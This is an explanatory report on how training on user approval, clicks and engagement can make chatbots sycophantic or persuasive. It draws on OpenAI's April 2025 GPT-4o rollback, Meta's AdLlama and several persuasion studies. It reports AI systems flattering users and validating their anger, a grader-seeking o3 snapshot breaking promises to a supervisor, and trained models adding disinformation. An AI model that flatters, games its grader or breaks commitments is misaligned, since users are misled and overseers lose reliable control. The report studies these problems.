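# Whether generative AI is being tuned for attention, persuasion and spread

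## How training could favour attention, persuasion or spread

Generative AI is software that produces text, images and other media on request. The text comes from language models, which are programs that learn from a vast body of writing how to continue a piece of text. Further training turns them into chatbots such as ChatGPT or into writing tools. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The companies behind these products decide which writing a model learns from, which answers get a high score and which version they release. Any of these decisions could favour text that holds attention, changes minds or spreads, whether or not anyone intended it.

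### From raw text to chatbot

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next token better. The Olmo 3 models, whose developers published every stage of the work, were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A pretrained model completes text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a Llama model from Meta at this stage continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces the right name, then goes on to executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

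Models can pick up persuasive habits even at this stage, because some of the training text is advertising, campaigning or plain argument. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) list three sources of persuasive behaviour in language models: such examples, rewards in later training and instructions in the prompt.

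Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict those answers. Choosing the answers also means choosing a style, so a collection full of one-sided argument will tend to produce a model that argues one side.

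Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. That score is the reward signal. People can't read and grade millions of answers, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the grade. In the common recipe, human raters look at two answers, A and B, and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits those numbers to the raters' choices through this formula:

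P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. That chance rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two.

Developers can train a reward model to predict any outcome they can record, whether or not it reflects quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to choose answers for further training. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, their system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, so a reward model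 can influence a conversation even without reinforcement learning.

Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". It stands in for what the developers want, and optimising hard for it tends to produce answers that score well without meeting the developers' aims. Companies therefore combine several signals, and how much weight each gets matters as much as which ones they choose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists considerations including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote the post after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

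Before a release, many companies run an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users one of two versions and compare their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta's tests ran for a week, typically with a tenth of the traffic on each version. If a company releases the version that people use more, usage has shaped the product, even if no training reward was based on it. Any one test has a weak effect because it only decides between two versions, while reinforcement learning scores a great many answers individually. The effect can still add up over many releases.

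Finally, an operator can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the user usually doesn't see. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the GPT-4o problem, and fully restoring the older model took about another day. An operator could also use the system prompt to make the chatbot end every reply with a question, recommend a product or favour one side of a dispute.

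### Four processes that look alike from outside

A suspicion that AI is "optimised to influence people" could refer to any of four processes.

Engagement tuning means training or selecting a model, on purpose or in effect, to get more clicks, time, messages or return visits. The practice is older than ChatGPT. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) cites Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft in 2014. Its designers optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session, and it averaged 23, compared with nine for text conversations between people.

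Persuasion tuning means training or selecting a model for how far it changes people's stated opinions, whatever those opinions are. Opinion steering means setting a model up, by training or by system prompt, to favour particular positions on contested questions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in chats about baseball. People worried about opinion steering, though there was no particular reason to think Grok had become more persuasive.

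Selection through copying can happen without any developer choosing it. People paste AI text into posts, emails and articles, readers repeat some of it, and part of what survives can end up in the training text of later models. A phrase or idea that spreads this way is a meme, and how well it spreads is separate from how much it harms the people who adopt it.

Each process can run without the others. A companion chatbot may keep someone talking for hours and leave every political opinion where it was. A steered model may argue so clumsily that it convinces nobody. The evidence that would establish each one differs too:

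| Process | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence | Inference from incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement tuning | A reward or release test that counts messages, time or return visits | Replies that flatter, or that end with a hook to keep the user talking | The company lives on advertising or subscriptions |
| Persuasion tuning | A reward model for opinion change, or imitation of the most persuasive conversations | A new version moves opinions further than the old one in a controlled trial | Campaigns and advertisers would pay for it |
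| Opinion steering | A system prompt or training guideline that names a position | Answers that lean one way across many contested questions | The owner or a government has a stake in the issue |
| Selection through copying | Records that trace widely copied outputs into later training text | Later models repeat phrases that spread widely | Platforms pay for posts that spread |

Direct evidence, the strongest kind, shows that a deployed product was tuned for engagement. Nie and colleagues state their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth" for chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Hackenburg and Tappin's team documented their persuasion reward model just as well, but they ran it in an experiment. Their work shows that persuasion tuning is feasible, but not whether any company does it.

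OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. This is direct evidence that OpenAI monitors return visits, but it doesn't establish that the metric feeds into training or decides which version ships. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit over revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", and to never using system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. These commitments don't establish how the models behave, because the same post concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that the company's own rules forbid.

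A chatbot's warmth is poor evidence that it was trained to increase engagement, because one behaviour can have several causes. Lambert credits training on human preferences with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that people now expect from chatbots. If raters simply prefer friendly answers, this training would produce that warmth without anyone tracking whether users return.

Business incentives are weaker evidence still. They show only that a company would gain from a practice, and they often conflict. For example, a subscription business profits when customers come back but loses them if they feel used.

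### Measuring a change of mind

Persuasion influences what people believe or do through their own thinking, so they could in principle resist it. Manipulation influences them by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, though its exact definition is disputed. Both show up the same way in opinion surveys, as a change in people's answers.

The standard measure is the persuasive effect, the difference in average opinion between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. Suppose 400 people rate the statement "the city should ban cars from its centre" from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). Half then chat with a bot that argues for the ban and half, the control group, with a bot that talks about gardening. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 58, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. People's answers drift a little between ratings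 whatever they have talked about, and subtracting the control group's average removes that drift.

Other studies divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. If the standard deviation is 25 here, the effect is 8 / 25 = 0.32 standard deviations, which many papers write as d = 0.32. This lets researchers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a five-point one, but it also makes the effect size depend on how varied the group's answers are. Among people who mostly agreed already, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 8-point difference would be 0.8 standard deviations.

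A third option is to count supporters, meaning people whose answers are above the midpoint. If the answers follow a bell curve, moving the average from 50 to 58 raises the share of supporters from 50% to about 63%. The same conversations that raise the average by 8 points therefore raise the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points.

Real results vary with the unit just as much. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on a universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. That was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points when they turned one of the questions into a yes-or-no vote. In standard deviations, this effect is close to that of the car ban, although 21 percentage points looks like far stronger persuasion than the car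 ban's 8.

Relative figures can also mislead. Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive, but this was a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points. All of these numbers are averages, so an effect of 8 points could mean that everyone's views shifted slightly or that one person in ten changed their views a lot.

### Persuasion that nobody aimed at

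Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They deliberately leave out intent, since a system can change minds without its designers planning it. This could happen in at least two ways, with a model becoming either better at persuading or more inclined to try.

Models seem to become more persuasive as they become more capable. Across 17 models instructed to persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects rose by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Post-training made a bigger difference. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, as far as the researchers could tell, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI's methods are private, so we can't tell whether the increase was deliberate or a side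 effect. In the same experiments, models persuaded more when they included more checkable claims in a conversation, so training for fuller, better-informed answers might also make a model more persuasive.

Training can also make a model more inclined to persuade by accident. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small open model to imitate factual arguments on harmless topics, then had it talk to simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to persuade them. On conspiracy theories, the share of first replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23% to 59%. On ordinary controversial topics, it hardly changed. The study measured only attempts to persuade, by one small model with no human listeners, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have believed the model.

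Developers can also train a model to persuade without making it more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training a model to imitate persuasive texts raised its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had persuaded people more than the other, added only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A documented aim of increasing persuasion therefore doesn't guarantee that the training worked. Increased persuasiveness is also, on its own, weak evidence that anyone aimed for it.

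## Training chatbots on user approval

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes they choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers can collect this feedback cheaply and in large amounts, and it comes from the people the product is for. But it records whether users liked an answer, not whether it was right. Someone who asks for an opinion on their business plan, for example, knows immediately whether the reply is pleasant but often can't judge its quality.

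Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far user approval diverges from accuracy. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas, an "objective" one that put accuracy above agreement and two sycophantic ones, and compared these with a baseline that had no such instruction. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model for a different answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the more sycophantic persona with 8.7%. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the objective persona 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the baseline 4.41, and found the objective persona less respectful and less trustworthy. Training on those ratings would move the model away from its most accurate version. However,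 the prompts changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the objective persona's manner more than its disagreement.

More flattery didn't bring more approval either, which suggests that users want a chatbot to be fairly agreeable but not endlessly so. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views about 72% of the time on one benchmark. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one.

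### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also saw ChatGPT's memory of the user worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

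The update generally scored well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI weighed these few testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update.

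The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable, and on Monday, 28 April, it began restoring an older version. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account a few days later, it called the launch "the wrong call".

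This is direct evidence that OpenAI rewarded user approval while training a product that 500 million people used each week. It's weaker evidence that the thumbs signal alone caused the flattery, because OpenAI made several changes at once and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

### Reward in training and choice before release

OpenAI used user approval as part of the reward when training the April update, and also considered it when deciding whether to release the update.

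To see how the reward works, suppose a user asks whether to quit a job for a shaky business idea. Answer A lays out the risks. It scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. Answer B cheers the user on, and scores 0.6 and 0.95. The total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, A wins by 0.82 to 0.67, and training makes cautious answers more likely. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the same answers score 0.66 and 0.81, so B wins and training makes cheerleading more likely. The two tie at 0.74 when accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and approval 0.4, so B wins whenever approval has more than two-thirds the weight of accuracy.

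Only the ratio between the weights matters, so adding a new approval signal to an existing one reduces accuracy's influence even if its weight stays the same. OpenAI may have meant this when it said that the changes had weakened its primary signal, though its account gives no weights.

An A/B test can only choose among versions that engineers have already built. If the popularity of five versions varies randomly along a bell curve, the most popular will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it increases flattery only to the extent that more popular versions also flatter more. Reinforcement learning can go beyond the existing versions because each update changes the model that produces the next round of answers.

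*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o in April. Engineers had made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. When OpenAI tested these on users, the standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, but OpenAI released it. If the employees are right, OpenAI chose HH partly because users came back to it more often, which means it tuned for engagement by selecting among versions as well as by rewarding user approval in training.

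OpenAI relied on user approval before HH, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to compare two responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called the approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. One person who worked on the model said the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

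Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed employees, but their reports fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong. The newspapers also reported that the April thumbs signal extended an existing practice, and that managers were watching daily use as well as approval.

### OpenAI's aims and its later changes

The rollback removed the worst version, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained were too sycophantic.

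OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests look good. It also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, which should help against flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that never contradicts them.

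In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It said it had changed how it uses feedback, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. The same month, it released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

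OpenAI then faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In a memo that the Journal described in December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of rankings like LM Arena. A spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

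These memos don't flatly contradict the August statement, because a company can want more people to visit every day without caring how long each visit lasts. But the number of daily users is an engagement metric, and the memo called for more use of approval data only months after overuse of that data had spoiled an update.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers can still use it in their own software through the API. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure somewhat understates its appeal, because free users had lost access to it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still many people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. OpenAI said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's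 warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Users' tastes therefore still influence the product, now partly through settings they choose.

### Models that side with the grader

In the worked example, training makes some kinds of answer more common. It could also teach a model to predict what its grader will reward and produce that, even in situations the training never covered. A study by OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), looked for this behaviour in snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

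A model that acts to satisfy its grader and a model that acts on its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions. They fine-tuned one copy of a snapshot on thousands of invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy got documents with the two swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what leadership wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

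A snapshot from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference in documents therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by almost 70 late in training. The trend was similar for choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots more often chose what the grader rewarded, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

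The tasks were about code and the grader was automated, so this isn't evidence that o3 learned to flatter anyone. The snapshots also weren't the product that OpenAI released. But the study suggests that if the grader is a reward model that predicts what users like, a model that has learned to pursue the grader's preferences has a general reason to flatter. Training it not to flatter in familiar situations might then teach it only where graders check for flattery.

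### How sycophantic current chatbots are

All the main developers' models still flatter to some degree, but estimates of how much vary widely. In one comparison, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026, *FIGS*) had a language model play a user who had a bad idea or an unfair grievance and pushed back over five messages. A second model judged whether the chatbot gave in or overpraised. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra in 27.4% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

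These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often people encounter sycophancy in ordinary use. The researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and preferred the one that a DeepSeek model failed, so the test is harder than everyday conversation.

Telling the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%. An operator can therefore remove most sycophancy, at least on this test, without retraining the model. But in a separate set of scenarios about people's feelings, the instruction led Gemini to dismiss or misrepresent what the user had shared in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this, while still reducing Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9%. The researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result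 suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without making a model cold.

Sycophancy rankings depend on the test. *FIGS* puts Grok lowest for sycophancy, but *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which used conflicts at work and in private life, found moderate-to-high sycophancy in an earlier Grok model. Of the ten models in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst. Results also vary with how the model is accessed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave four companies' models the same prompts through their chat apps and their APIs and found different results. Most benchmarks use the API, while the public mostly uses the apps.

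Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments for than against, but this sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. If competition for users' approval were making models more flattering, it should have risen. The lack of a trend fits the finding that users like flattery only up to a point. The study doesn't show what caused the sycophancy, which could come from training on either paid raters' preferences or users' clicks.

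### Effects on political attitudes

In three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conversations with a disagreeable chatbot did the opposite. The experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press, participants first said how strongly they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

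The study also separated two parts of sycophancy. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, but the attitude change came from the one-sided choice of facts. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users could therefore still entrench their opinions by leaving out facts that support the other side.

These chatbots were designed to be sycophantic, however, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the same study had no effect on attitudes. In their own experiment, ordinary AI advice brought people's decisions closer together. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give away or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then had no chat, while others chatted for up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one prompted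 to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap in the group without a chat. The extra-sycophantic chatbot, whose considerations were 77% supportive, narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. The added sycophancy removed the moderating effect, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without AI. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

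One explanation is that people expect a chatbot to take their side and discount its answers accordingly, but still learn from the counterarguments and facts that remain. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how its user feels. Users who recognize the flattery can correct for its predictable slant, though they still learn less than they would from a frank adviser. Users who don't recognize it mistake political accommodation for information. Consistent with this explanation, the views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment than those of less frequent users.

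The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. One compared deliberately sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones on polarised issues. The other tested an ordinary chatbot, mostly on economic decisions about which few people hold partisan views. The ordinary chatbot is closer to what most people use, but the political topics are more relevant to public opinion.

Naveed and Fain come nearest to combining the two. People discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with an ordinary chatbot (the baseline) or one given a sycophantic or objective persona. They changed their ratings in 36 to 39% of discussions whichever version they used, with no significant difference. Their opinions moved away from neutral in 28% of discussions with the baseline, 26% with the strongly sycophantic persona and 19% with the objective one. Confidence fell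 in 14% of objective discussions and only 4% of baseline ones. Overall, the baseline was more like the sycophantic persona than the objective one. But there were only about 50 people per version and no group without a chat, so the study can't show whether the baseline strengthened opinions or just didn't weaken them. Flattery didn't keep people talking longer either, as they exchanged slightly more messages with the objective persona, though this difference could easily be chance.

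The evidence that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves is firmer outside politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants on personal conflicts. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than a conversation with an AI that held back from flattery. The experiments don't show how people would have fared with no AI.

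Training on user approval rewards a chatbot for agreeing with whoever is rating it, so in principle it should strengthen each user's existing political views, whichever side they favour. *AI Pandering* (2026) found this pattern in conversations that ChatGPT and Grok had with language models playing users of various political outlooks. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed.

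Approval training could still push everyone in the same direction when the chatbot can't tell where a user stands. Suppose 60% of the people who rate answers favour a policy, and everyone gives a thumbs-up to the answers they agree with. An answer in favour then earns 60% approval and an answer against earns 40%, so training would teach the chatbot the majority's view. Once a user has revealed their position, agreeing with it earns full approval whichever side they are on. The direction of influence therefore depends on how much the chatbot knows about the user, which is increasing as companies add memory. Researchers at Penn State and MIT studied 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. They found that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them and to mirror their views in long conversations.

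## Training on clicks, sales and simulated votes

People click on an advert because they want a closer look at the product, and the click leaves a record that a company can train a model on without asking anyone to rate the advert's text. Purchases, votes and long conversations leave similar records. Training on them rewards a model for what people do after reading its text, whether or not they thought well of it.

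### Meta's advert writer

The clearest documented case is AdLlama, a language model that writes text for Facebook adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained it on clicks and tested it on the company's advertisers. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) covers numerous earlier systems that optimised advert text for clicks or similar measures, often by reinforcement learning.

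AdLlama is part of a tool for setting up adverts. An advertiser types a line such as "Come visit the bookstore today", and the model suggests other wordings. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the advert. Meta's delivery system can then favour the versions that perform best. Earlier models in the tool were trained to imitate adverts that a larger language model or a contractor had rewritten according to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question".

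To train on clicks instead, the team had to separate the effect of an advert's words from the effect of its picture or its audience. Meta already had suitable data, because it let advertisers submit several texts of their own for one advert and tested them with everything else unchanged. The team took texts with at least 2,000 views each and formed about 7 million pairs, treating the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the preferred one in each pair. They then trained a reward model on these pairs with the same formula that developers use for human raters' choices. Here, each "choice" summed up the behaviour of thousands of Facebook users.

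The reward model was a weak judge. Given two texts it hadn't seen before, it picked the more-clicked one about 57% of the time, when a coin toss would manage 50%. Reinforcement learning can still profit from a judge like this, because a slight tilt adds up over many updates. AdLlama wrote advert texts, and each update pushed it towards a higher value of

score = r − β × drift − α × length

Here r is the reward model's rating, drift measures how far AdLlama has moved from the model it started as, and length counts tokens. The weights β and α set the size of the two penalties. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long adverts without it. Even with both penalties, the reward model's rating kept rising after the text had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. Lambert warns of this problem when developers optimise hard for a proxy. The team used a second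 reward model and a small set of human ratings to help choose which snapshot of AdLlama to use.

Meta then ran an A/B test from 16 February to 25 April 2024, randomly giving 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the newest imitation model. They created about 640,000 advert variations. Click-through was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). The rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a difference of two clicks per thousand views. Given the standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

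This is direct evidence that a large platform tuned a product for engagement and that the tuning worked. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better text, because Meta counted clicks on all the adverts each advertiser made for immediate response, including those with text that people had written or edited. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations from the same number of adverts, averaging 19.9 against 16.8. The delivery system therefore had more texts to choose from, which could raise click-through even if the typical text was no more enticing.

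Jiang and colleagues measured clicks and views, not what readers believed afterwards, so their test reveals little about opinion. They didn't train on purchases, which are too rare to give a clean signal. Every text was an advert, and a human advertiser with a reputation to protect had to approve it before it ran. But the method needs only texts and a numerical measure of how well each one did, and the researchers suggest using it to rewrite public-awareness messages about vaccination or energy use. They also suggest feeding the results of AI-written adverts back into training. AdLlama learned in a single round from texts that people had written, so it could only discover what already worked. A model that learned from its own adverts could try approaches that no advertiser had thought of.

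### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training that rewards success with an audience makes a model less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be compelling and to stay faithful to the source.

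For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated an audience of 20 people, who commented on both versions and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. These people came from a collection of character biographies that includes figures from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

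El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever version most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each member of the audience said about the two versions, so that the model can learn which parts of a pitch people liked. The trained models then competed against their untrained selves on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked everyone's output for five kinds of misbehaviour. These are the results for text feedback:

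| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Wins against untrained self | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Wins against untrained self | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Wins against untrained self | 57.5% | 52.4% |
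| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. The engagement gain means that Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons, where an even match would give 50%. Llama's engagement also rose, but its disinformation fell by 28.9%. Even after training, Qwen produced disinformation less often than Llama did at any stage.

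"Disinformation" also has an unusually broad meaning here. GPT-4o applied the label to any post or campaign statement with a number that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta and the trained model wrote 80. That is a real fault in a news post, but most readers would call it an error rather than disinformation. The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which many human candidates use.

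The headline figures for sales and elections each combine results from more than one trained model. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the sales gain is from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise is from text feedback. For elections, they report Llama's 4.9% gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language. That version of Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes.

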